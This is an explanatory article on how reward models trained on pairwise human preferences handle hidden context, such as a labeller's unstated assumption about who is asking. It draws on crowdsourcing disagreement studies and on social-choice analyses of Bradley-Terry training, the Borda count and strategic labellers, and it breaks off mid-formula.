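# What a reward model should learn when a labeller's unstated reason flips a preference

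## How an unstated reason enters the training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for judgements that no program can check against a correct answer, such as which of two explanations is clearer or which tone is kinder. Labellers, usually paid contractors, compare answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and developers use those scores to train the language model.

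The labeller is often not the person who asked the question, so choosing between two answers takes some guesswork about who is asking and why. The data doesn't include this guess. Another labeller who guesses differently can rank the same two answers in the opposite order, and the reward model is then trained on two contradictory records without the reason they differ.

Developers still train on such comparisons. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes crowd workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", and Google DeepMind's November 2025 *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the training material. *JudgmentBench* (2026) counts preferences and rubrics (written criteria for grading an answer) as the two dominant forms of feedback where no automatic check exists. AI models now do some of the comparing too, though outsiders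 do not know how much, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An AI labeller that sees only the question also has to guess about the asker, as a human would.

### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave the procedure its classic form. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors and took most of its prompts (the texts users send to the model) from OpenAI's customers. A labeller ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

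Other teams show two answers at a time and let the labeller mark how much better one of them is. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work collected choices on an eight-point scale and then reduced them to a binary signal before training the reward model, and says in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone does the same. Each training example then contains only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

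*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes a record from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of chatbots. The user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the second answer, perhaps because the name was right or perhaps because they liked the caution, and the record is the same in both cases.

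Turning such records into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The chance that a labeller prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and comparisons can't determine an absolute score.

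Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as the formula can make them. For a single pair that many labellers have compared, the gap between the two scores settles where the formula's probability matches the observed share. If 73 in 100 chose A, A's score ends up about 1 higher than B's. Under this formula, a split vote can only mean that the two answers are close in quality and people waver between them. But a vote that split because the labellers imagined different askers produces the same small gap.

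The next step is to train the language model. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model but learn from the same kind of comparison. With either approach, labellers are not involved at this stage to explain what they assumed, and an assumption that made sense for one imagined asker affects the answers everyone gets.

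### What the labeller had to suppose

Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to do their best to infer what the user intended and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that a user's real intention could differ from the one a labeller inferred.

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small formal model of this. A user has an intent and picks a prompt that expresses part of it. The labeller reads the prompt, infers an intent, or more often a range of possible intents, and chooses on that basis. The dataset includes the prompt and the choice but not the inferred intent.

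*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a labeller's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. In the paper's notation, an answer a has a value u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, but the reward model must score the answer from a alone. The definition is broad enough to include the labeller's identity, the objective the labeller was working to, the month of the year, and even noise in a person's judgement. The kind of unstated reason that matters most for a reward model's users is narrower. It is a fact about the asker, or about what will happen to the answer, that the labeller had to assume.

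Some facts of this sort do more than shade a judgement. A preference reversal occurs when a change of context alone, with the question and both answers fixed, changes which answer people prefer. Pitis and colleagues connect the idea to a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it should hold under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. They think that many comparisons, perhaps most, ask labellers for a non-basic judgement. (Psychologists have long used "preference reversal" for something else. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recount the older sense, in which a person picks A over B in a direct choice and yet rates B higher on a numerical scale.)

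The simplest example is the user's expertise. Which reply to a technical question is better may depend on how much schooling the user has had, and often nothing in the question indicates this.

Stakes work differently, because the answer matters more in some contexts than in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college admissions whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but a poorer student may never find out how to afford college.

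A labeller's preference can also depend on where they assume the answer will be used. Ouyang and colleagues observe that toxic text could do harm in a deployed chatbot but be useful as training data for a toxicity detector. Early in the project, they had labellers mark whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the output would be used, and asked narrower ones instead, such as whether the output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. This wording specifies the setting, so labellers don't have to guess it.

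### Four causes, one record

Labellers often disagree. Those who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Pitis and colleagues put the typical rate nearer 65%, compared with 50% by chance. These agreement rates don't show why labellers disagree.

In an invented example, a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. Answer A, written in everyday words, advises against taking ibuprofen regularly, suggests paracetamol instead and recommends talking to a pharmacist. Answer B is technical and describes how the two drugs act together on the kidney and which blood values to monitor. Most labellers choose A, and one chooses B.

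That labeller may have misread an answer or clicked on the wrong one. Or the two answers may have seemed about equally good, and the labeller picked one because the form had no box for a tie. Ghafouri and colleagues extend this possibility to people who have no opinion and answer because someone asked. They cite a classic 1964 study of public opinion in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart often gave close to random answers. They accept that clear differences in quality are a different case. A choice between two concrete answers about ibuprofen is probably more reliable than a response to a survey question on policy.

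The labeller may also have made the choice deliberately. They may like dense, technical prose and choose it whoever is asking, which is a stable difference of taste. Or they may normally choose A but have assumed this time that the user was a nurse at work, who has no use for advice to see a pharmacist.

All four cases add the same record to the dataset, with B chosen and A rejected. Further questions would distinguish them. If the same labeller sees the same pair a week later, the slip will probably not recur, the toss-up may go either way, and the other two choices should repeat. If the labellers then learn that the asker is a patient with no medical training, the one who likes technical prose will still pick B, but the one who had pictured a nurse will switch to A. That switch is the only preference reversal among the four, and the only disagreement that recording one more fact about the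 asker would have removed.

So asking twice helps catch slips and toss-ups, but it does not separate taste from assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar problem with the word "helpful" in labelling instructions. One labeller takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, and each can apply that reading consistently. In such cases they would repair the question, and keep personalised reward models for people who really value different things. The same reasoning applies to the labeller who imagined a nurse, because a reward model that learned "likes technical answers" about this person would have learned something false.

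Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help separate these causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous forced choices determine only how often each answer is chosen overall. An even split could come from labellers who each waver between the answers, from two equal camps with firm preferences, or from labellers who would all have answered "can't say" if the form had allowed it. Even the paper's firm camps mix two of the causes above, because a labeller who always pictures a nurse chooses as consistently as one who always likes technical prose.

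Real datasets mix several sources of disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disputed comparisons by hand and found errors, matters of taste and differing assumptions about the user's expertise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on labeller disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn. Errors and choices between near-equal responses are mostly random. Taste and assumptions are both systematic, but a model needs to know who the labeller was to learn taste, and what user the labeller had in mind to learn assumptions.

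### The medicine question in numbers

This example leaves out slips, toss-ups and taste to isolate the effect of the assumption. Of the people who send the ibuprofen question, 80% are laypeople and 20% are clinicians, and each answer has a value for each kind of asker. The values are made up and use an arbitrary unit, with higher being better.

| Who is asking | Share of askers | Worth of plain answer A | Worth of technical answer B |
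|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 80% | 6 | 4 |
| Clinician | 20% | 1 | 10 |

A layperson finds A more useful than B, but B still helps somewhat. A clinician gets almost nothing from A. Suppose also that labellers picture the two kinds of asker in the same proportions, four laypeople to every clinician, and choose the answer more useful to the person they pictured. This assumption is generous to the labellers, since crowd workers might rarely think of a clinician.

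*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a similar pair, medical experts and untrained users. In that paper, the experts also tend to ask different questions, so the wording can hint at who is asking, whereas in the table both kinds of user type exactly the same words.

The reward model receives the question and an answer, but not the hidden context, such as whether the user is a layperson or a clinician. Its designers can marginalise, which means learning one verdict per comparison by averaging over that context. Standard training already does this, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others and ignores the size of each win. Designers can instead elicit the context by recording it, inferring it or specifying it in advance, so that the reward model scores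 each answer once for a layperson and once for a clinician. Or they can train the assistant to ask the user a clarifying question before answering, such as whether the user works in healthcare. This takes a little of the user's time and helps only if the reply changes the answer.

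## Crowd workers who were asked why they disagreed

Recording the context behind a split vote helps only if there was a context and someone can recover it. Crowdsourcing researchers looked for the reasons behind disagreements in simpler tasks, where labellers judged sentences, online comments or pairs of words. They hired many of these labellers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Nobody in these studies compared two chatbot answers, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy. But the researchers could return to a disputed item, change what the labellers knew, and collect the labels again, which a finished preference dataset doesn't allow.

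Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's work on medical text did much to establish the view that disagreement carries information. Their labellers read sentences that mentioned two medical terms and chose the relation between them, such as a drug treating or causing a disease. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty argued that many people's labels for the same sentence usefully show the range of reasonable readings. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which builds on those experiments, describes how hiring too few labellers per item or taking a majority vote hides that range.

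Aroyo and Welty also claimed that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus, but their method doesn't depend on this claim. A crowd's opinion doesn't determine whether ibuprofen is risky with lisinopril, though disagreement within the crowd may show that different readers need different explanations of the risk.

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 at seven venues and objected that the standard idea of "ground truth" treats disagreement as technical noise. Their review covers how people produce labels, so it supports Aroyo and Welty's complaint but doesn't retest which disagreements go away when labellers learn more. The evidence on that comes from older experiments.

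### More labellers and more text

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether a split vote could be resolved by hiring more labellers or showing them more of the surrounding text. In their task, a labeller reads one sentence, assumes it is true, and judges how likely a second sentence is to be true. For example, if the first sentence says that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, she is certainly outside, certainly not in her living room, and may or may not have brown hair.

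They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and asked 50 people to judge each pair on a slider from definitely false to definitely true. After they removed unreliable labellers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgements each. They rescaled each person's answers because some people use the ends of a slider more than others.

If disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the judgements of each pair should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set ten judgements aside and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten judgements. A single curve was enough for most pairs. For 20% of them, the second model had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and where the two models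 differed, the one with extra clusters usually predicted better. Hiring more labellers for these pairs would only make the split clearer. Some groups disagreed about the meaning of a word, such as whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

This shows that a split recurs in a new sample of people, but not that each person would give the same answer again, because nobody judged a pair twice. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also inferred the likely reasons from the sentences instead of asking the labellers.

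They also found that a model trained in the usual way does not pick up such splits. They trained BERT, a language model, on the datasets' original single labels and looked only at pairs where it chose the majority's answer. Even on these pairs, its probabilities for the possible labels matched people's judgements poorly. The mismatch, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.37, while random variation alone would have given 0.03.

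Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expected the objection that labellers might disagree about isolated sentences because each fills in the missing details differently, which is close to the idea of hidden context. To test this, they made a second version of sentences from Wikipedia by swapping one word in each for a related one. Some labellers judged only the two words, others the two sentences, and others the second sentence after reading the whole paragraph around the first.

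Labellers disagreed more when they saw more text. The average variance of their judgements was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The advantage of the model with several clusters also grew from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but was about the same for paragraphs, at 0.22. When labellers saw only "boating" and "picnicking", they generally agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text ruled out picnicking, and a smaller group thought it left the question open.

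Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suspect that people share default readings of words on their own, while a longer text gives them more from which to draw different inferences. They call the result exploratory. Reading a paragraph also takes more effort, which could by itself raise the variance, although tiredness should not produce a second cluster.

The paragraphs were whatever happened to surround each sentence, and nobody had chosen them to settle the disputed point, so this result doesn't show that context is unhelpful. In the ibuprofen example, the equivalent would be showing labellers the user's last ten messages in the hope that one of them mentioned a job. The experiment did not test the equivalent of telling labellers that the user is a nurse.

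Labellers sometimes disagree even when only one label is correct. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) examined sentences such as "she began the book", which leave out what she began to do with it. The labellers disagreed because it was hard to imagine a different scenario, and usually only one label was correct. In those cases, training a model on both labels would preserve a mistake. Similarly, some labellers of the medicine question may never think of a clinician. Their votes for the plain answer are evidence about what suits a layperson, and they don't count against the technical answer for a nurse.

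### Giving labellers a chance to argue

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked labellers for their reasons in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They recruited 316 people for two tasks. In one, labellers decided whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic, using 40 reviews that had split earlier labellers three to two. In the other, labellers decided whether a sentence stated that a particular person had lived or died in a particular place. This second task had an official definition and reference answers for 25 of its 40 sentences.

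Each labeller first labelled texts alone and predicted whether others would agree. Those who expected disagreement chose reasons from a list of six, such as missing context, contradictory evidence, a fuzzy definition of the category, or personal taste. The researchers then put labellers into groups of three with one dissenter, and each group discussed its disputed texts in two rounds of online chat. Afterwards, each member privately chose a label again, with "irresolvable" as a third option, and again gave reasons for the disagreement. Up to three groups discussed each text, except for the ten most disputed texts in each task, which up to 16 groups each discussed. After dropouts, 308 groups remained.

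The researchers counted a disagreement as resolved if everyone in the group ended on the same one of the two original labels. "Resolvable" therefore describes the outcome of one group's discussion, and another group could reach a different result on the same text.

The reasons differed greatly between the two tasks:

| Reason labellers chose | Place sentences, before discussion | Place sentences, after | Reviews, before discussion | Reviews, after |
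|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 49% | 24% | 4% | 4% |
| Contradictory evidence | 18% | 11% | 43% | 23% |

After the discussion, 43% of labellers in the sarcasm task also blamed a fuzzy definition, against 28% in the other task.

Some kinds of disagreement were much harder to settle than others. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of resolving a case were about a ninth as high when everyone in a group called it a matter of taste as when nobody did. Fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence each cut the odds to less than a quarter. Missing context had no such effect, and among the resolved cases with a reference answer, groups that blamed missing context were more likely to have settled on the right label. Schaekermann and colleagues do not report what share of disagreements was resolved overall.

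Missing context did not stop the labellers from agreeing, even though the chat supplied none and nobody in the group knew where the person in the sentence had lived. The definition told them not to guess at facts that the sentence left out, so they could agree once they noticed that someone had guessed. One labeller recalled that others had pointed out things "some of us had assumed in the sentence". As with the labeller who pictured a nurse, the assumption came to light because someone else didn't share it. The rule for the place sentences was to drop the assumption, but a labeller who has to choose between two answers for an unknown user has to make one.

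Hearing other people's reasons seems to have helped labellers more than reconsidering their labels alone. Labellers who took part in the discussion became more accurate on the place sentences with reference answers. The researchers found no such gain among 24 people who only reconsidered their labels, or among 26 who learned that others disagreed but not why, though these groups were small. *Cicero* (2019) describes a system in which labellers argue live over several turns. The system raised their average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on a task of the same type, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems that showed labellers more general justifications. All these gains are on questions with a right answer, where much of the disagreement that discussion removes comes from mistakes.

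Some groups may also have agreed just to finish the task, and the researchers offered a 50-cent bonus when everyone in a group chose the correct answer. To check for conformity, they looked at groups that began two against one. About half ended with the original majority's answer, which the researchers took as a sign that members were not simply following the majority. This is fairly weak evidence, because the other half includes all the groups that never agreed, so the figures would look the same even if groups very rarely adopted the lone dissenter's answer.

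### Explanations in place of guidelines

Schaekermann and colleagues required labellers to resolve their disagreements themselves, whereas *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) leaves the decision to whoever ordered the labels. Suppose a team wants pictures of cats, and labellers disagree about a cartoon cat. The team could have written a rule about cartoons in advance only if it had foreseen the problem, and Chang and colleagues point out that complete guidelines are hard to write even for concepts that seem simple. Dismissing labellers who disagree doesn't help either, because they may be honest but have a different idea of what counts as a cat.

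With Revolt, labellers explain their choices after they disagree. They then sort the disputed items into groups of similar cases, and the team decides how to label each group. In the researchers' experiments, this produced high-quality labels without written guidelines. It cost more than ordinary labelling, but the team could reuse the groups if it later decided to define the labels differently.

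The labellers don't have to agree, because the team removes the inconsistency from the data by deciding what it wants. This works for cartoon cats because the team knows what the pictures are for. A chatbot developer can't decide that everyone who asks about ibuprofen is a nurse, but could use the same procedure to find out that the votes split over the asker's job, and then record it.

### Unsure labellers and labellers who are sure of different things

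Collecting explanations for every item is expensive, so it would help to know which disputes need more context and which need a clearer rule. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tried to tell them apart from the labels alone. They asked labellers to mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. A wide range means the labeller is unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. They call it disagreement when different labellers' ranges overlap less, after allowing for the width of the ranges.

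The study used two tasks of 50 items each. In one, labellers rated how closely two words are related, and in the other, how toxic a comment from a Wikipedia discussion page was. One set of labellers saw only the items. A second set also saw context, which was an example sentence for each word or the comment being replied to. Instead of context, a third set saw extra rules that other labellers had written after discussing disputed items. One rule was that statements about policies, as opposed to people, are not toxic. Each item received about five ratings from each set of labellers.

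Each remedy worked best on the problem it was meant to fix. Among the 10% of items that labellers had been least sure about, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the 10% with the most disagreement, the new rules reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments.

The percentages probably overstate the effects, because a tenth of 50 items is only five, and items with extreme scores tend to get less extreme ones when new people rate them. But this drift would appear whichever remedy the labellers received, and only the matching remedy produced a significant drop. The contrast between the two remedies is therefore more convincing than the size of either effect.

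When Chen and Zhang gave context for every item, average disagreement rose slightly, by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. Neither rise met their threshold for significance, but both were in the same direction as Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's result. Chen and Zhang think the earlier comment may have clarified the situation and so exposed different ideas of what counts as toxic.

Context can also undo a shared assumption. Labellers were less sure how closely "bank" and "money" are related after reading a sentence about a man sitting on a river bank. They had probably all been thinking of the same kind of bank until the sentence made them consider another. Chen and Zhang regard this as a real increase in uncertainty that a dataset's makers would probably want to know about.

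The method can miss hidden context, because a labeller who assumes the user is a nurse without noticing the assumption does not feel unsure. Asked to rate the technical answer, this labeller would mark a narrow range near the top, while a colleague who assumes the user is a patient would mark a narrow range lower down. The method would classify the case as disagreement and send it to a group discussion, although one fact about the user would settle it. The discussion might still bring out the two assumptions.

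### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The labellers' own explanations are then the most direct evidence of what they assumed, but people may make up a sensible reason after the fact. A labeller who chose the technical answer because it looked thorough might later say, and believe, that they chose it because the user could be a nurse.

The data from Schaekermann and colleagues can't rule this out. The share of labellers who blamed missing context for disagreements over the place sentences roughly halved after the discussion. The discussion may have shown them what they really disagreed about, or it may have given them a more plausible explanation to offer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because only labellers who expected disagreement gave reasons the first time. Labellers also picked their reasons from a list, which can suggest a reason they would not have thought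 of.

The link between reasons and outcomes has a similar weakness. The statistical model used the reasons labellers gave after the discussion, when they already knew how it had gone. A labeller whose group had failed to agree might well conclude that the case was a matter of taste. The failure would then explain the stated reason, rather than the reverse.

How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the explanations. If the developer attaches "assumed a nurse" to one labeller's vote and trains on it as fact, a made-up reason makes that record false. But even if nobody was thinking of nurses when they voted, it may be true that a nurse needs the technical answer, and the explanation has then identified a fact worth recording for future comparisons. The accuracy gains from discussion are consistent with this, since a reason can help the people who hear it whether or not it caused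 the speaker's original choice. Explanations are therefore better evidence about which facts could matter than about what a particular labeller was thinking.

A developer can check an individual explanation by telling the labeller who the asker is and showing them the same two answers again. The same test separates taste from assumption. None of these experiments included quite this test. Chen and Zhang showed the changed context to new labellers, and Schaekermann and colleagues kept the same labellers but had no missing fact to give them.

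## One reward model trained on two labelling objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model, which none of those crowdsourcing studies did, and they knew what information it lacked. They used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Each conversation ends with two replies and a record of which one a labeller chose. Labellers were asked to choose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half. The merged data doesn't show which instruction a labeller was following, so the instruction is hidden context. It can also cause a preference reversal. If a user asks for help with a crime, detailed guidance is the more helpful reply and a refusal is the less harmful one.

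At first, a reward model could easily tell from the prompt which standard to apply, because most prompts in the helpful half were innocent requests and most in the harmless half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite instruction. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original labeller 63% of the time when both followed the same instruction. The experiment is therefore a harsher test than the original dataset.

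The researchers built their reward models from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model, and tested them in two ways. The first test used 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful material. The researchers counted how often a reward model scored the harmful reply higher. The second test measured how often a reward model agreed with labellers about which of two replies to an ordinary request was more helpful.

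A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of pairs and agreed with labellers on helpfulness 72.6% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply in 3.7% of pairs, but its agreement on helpfulness was 49.5%, about chance. The model trained on both kinds of label still preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of pairs and agreed on helpfulness 68.2% of the time. Marginalisation thus kept most of the agreement on helpfulness and halved the preference for harmful replies, compared with training on the helpfulness labels alone.

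### How votes become a ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this with the model u(a, z), the value of answer a when the hidden context is z. A labeller in context z chooses the answer with the higher value, or picks at random if the values are equal. Votes vary only because z varies from one labeller to the next. The share of votes for a over b is then

p(a, b) = chance that u(a, z) > u(b, z) + half the chance of a tie

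The reward model learns from these shares alone. The Borda count of an answer is its average share against all the answers in the set:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over every answer b

The researchers' proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers in this order assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the argument in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. If the scores predict too few wins for an answer, raising its score improves the fit, and if they predict too many, lowering it improves the fit. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. All the answers face the same rivals, so a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, and ranking the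 answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count. Ernst Zermelo published the central equation in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every labeller agrees about them. Real reward models have less freedom than the proof allows, because one network scores every answer to every prompt, and a change that fits one comparison can disturb others. The theorem is therefore best read as a description of what the training objective rewards, which a particular network may only approximate.

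### The medicine question, averaged two ways

In the ibuprofen example, 80% of labellers choose the plain answer A and 20% the technical answer B. Bradley-Terry training sets the gap between the scores to match that split:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The expected utility of an answer is its value to each kind of asker, weighted by how common they are:

A: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.0
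B: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2

The reward model scores A clearly higher, although B is worth slightly more on average. Laypeople gain 2 points from getting A instead of B, while clinicians lose 9, but a vote counts each as one preference. B has the higher average when clinicians make up more than 2 in 11 askers, or about 18%, but B wins the vote only when they exceed 50%.

Training the language model can then amplify the result. In the idealised formula that Halpern and colleagues give, the odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the score gap multiplied by the strength of the training. A gap of ln 4 makes the odds of A four times as high at a strength of 1, and 64 times as high at a strength of 3. At a strength of 3, a chatbot that had been equally likely to give either answer would give A about 98% of the time, to clinicians as well as laypeople.

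The mistake itself lowers the average value by only 0.2 points here, from 5.2 for a chatbot that always gives B to 5.0 for one that always gives A. A chatbot that could identify who was asking and gave each person the better answer would average 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8. A better way of averaging therefore recovers only 0.2 of the missing 1.8 points, and the rest is lost by giving everyone the same answer.

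### A third answer can change the order of the first two

With only two answers, the Borda count always agrees with the majority. With three, it may not, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with an example:

| Answer | Value | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| D | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| E | always 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

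C has by far the highest expected utility, and 60% of labellers prefer it to D and to E. But D beats E in 90% of comparisons, which raises D's average win rate above C's. Without E, C would have come first. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one head-to-head a Condorcet winner. The failures that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists for reward models include the Borda count ranking another option above a Condorcet winner.

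This matters for language models because the answers in a dataset are whatever the model generated. Halpern and colleagues point out that many are paraphrases of one another, and that adding near-copies of an answer can change the scores of the rest. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, though someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

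### When a vote does match the average value

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that marginalisation does rank answers by expected utility when hidden context acts like ordinary noise. The noise for each answer is the difference between its value in a particular context and its average value. This noise must follow the same distribution for every answer and be independent across answers. Small differences between two answers' noise must also be possible, a technical condition that normal and uniform noise both meet.

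A labeller who misjudges each answer by a random amount fits this description. So the slips and toss-ups behind some split votes do little harm to the ranking, as long as they are equally common for all answers and there is enough data.

The asker's job does not meet this condition. For a layperson, A is 1.0 above its average and B is 1.2 below its own. For a clinician, A is 4.0 below and B is 4.8 above. These differences vary in size between the answers, and the asker's job moves both answers at once in opposite directions. Many preference reversals will violate the condition in this way, because a fact that makes one answer better often makes its rival worse.

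### What more comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover expected utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Suppose one answer is always worth 0, and a second is worth 3 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half. The second answer is better because its average is 1. If it is instead worth 1 and −3, its average is −1 and the first answer is better. In both cases, exactly half of labellers choose each answer. Because the data are identical, an algorithm must produce the same ranking for both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

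The medicine question has the same problem. If B were worth 8 to a clinician instead of 10, its expected utility would fall from 5.2 to 4.8, below A's 5.0, but every clinician would still prefer B and the vote would still be 80 to 20.

Some other kinds of data would help. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that ordinary least-squares regression would recover the expected utility if labellers gave each answer a numerical value. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that people preferred models trained on such strength-of-preference feedback, and that these models scored higher on benchmarks. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that having people choose the best of three answers can reveal whether those who like one answer also tend to like another, which comparing pairs cannot. Halpern and colleagues add that, under some assumptions, two comparisons from each labeller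 are enough to identify the types of labeller and how common each type is.

But people use rating scales differently, so one labeller's 8 may be another's 6. And a labeller who pictures a layperson asking can only report how good the answers are for a layperson. Averaging ratings therefore gives the right answer to the medicine question only if labellers picture clinicians as often as clinicians actually ask.

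### Extreme preferences and dishonest votes

The Pell Grant example shows why a developer might want expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues judge that mentioning the grant has the higher expected utility, because it helps low-income students far more than it bothers the majority who vote against it. The Borda count in effect replaces each value with its rank among the alternatives, so it doesn't reflect how much more the mention matters to those students than to the majority.

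The researchers also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Suppose 1% of askers value B at 1,000 and everyone else is a layperson from the table. B's expected utility is then almost 14, against about 6 for A, so the 1% determine which answer everyone reads. This may be right if those people would die without the information in B, but it seems wrong if they simply feel very strongly about technical prose. A method that ignores intensity doesn't let a small group decide the result this way, and Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable answers over ones that divide people. Critics say that it rewards blandness for the same reason.

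So the choice between the two rules depends partly on what the hidden context is. Other people can check that a clinician needs the technical answer more, but the strength of a taste is much harder to compare between people and much easier to exaggerate.

Labellers can try to manipulate the Borda count too. In the example with C, D and E, suppose each context is a different labeller. The 60% who like C best rank D second and E third. If some of them falsely report that they prefer E to D, D's win rate against E falls while C's win rates stay the same. D loses its lead once just over 10% of all labellers do this. Here the lie raises expected utility, but other labellers can use the same tactic to promote an option that lowers it.

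Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied this incentive in methods built for labellers with diverse preferences. They proved that two such methods reward misreporting, and that for one of them a single strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. With k labellers, any method that never rewards misreporting may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average value. They proposed taking a median across labellers' estimated preferences, which removes most of the incentive under extra assumptions.

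These worst-case results concern people who care what the final model does and know how to influence it. A contractor paid to compare answers about ibuprofen probably has little reason to lie. The college chatbot's customers have more reason to, because they will use the model that their feedback shapes. The labeller who pictured a nurse was honest, so a method that discourages lying would not correct that assumption.

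### Other ways to count the same votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a developer who learns the vote shares can use them to apply either of two other well-known voting rules, with no further information. The Copeland rule ranks each answer by how many rivals it beats by majority vote, and the maximin rule uses its worst result against any rival. Some developers already use something like the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that if several people label each comparison and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, training on those choices follows the Copeland rule.

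Another option is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, instead of giving each answer a single score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares it with standard training on how much average value each could lose in the worst case. In the paper's model, each person assigns answers values from 0 to 1 and chooses between them according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A parameter β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, so 1 is perfect.

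If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

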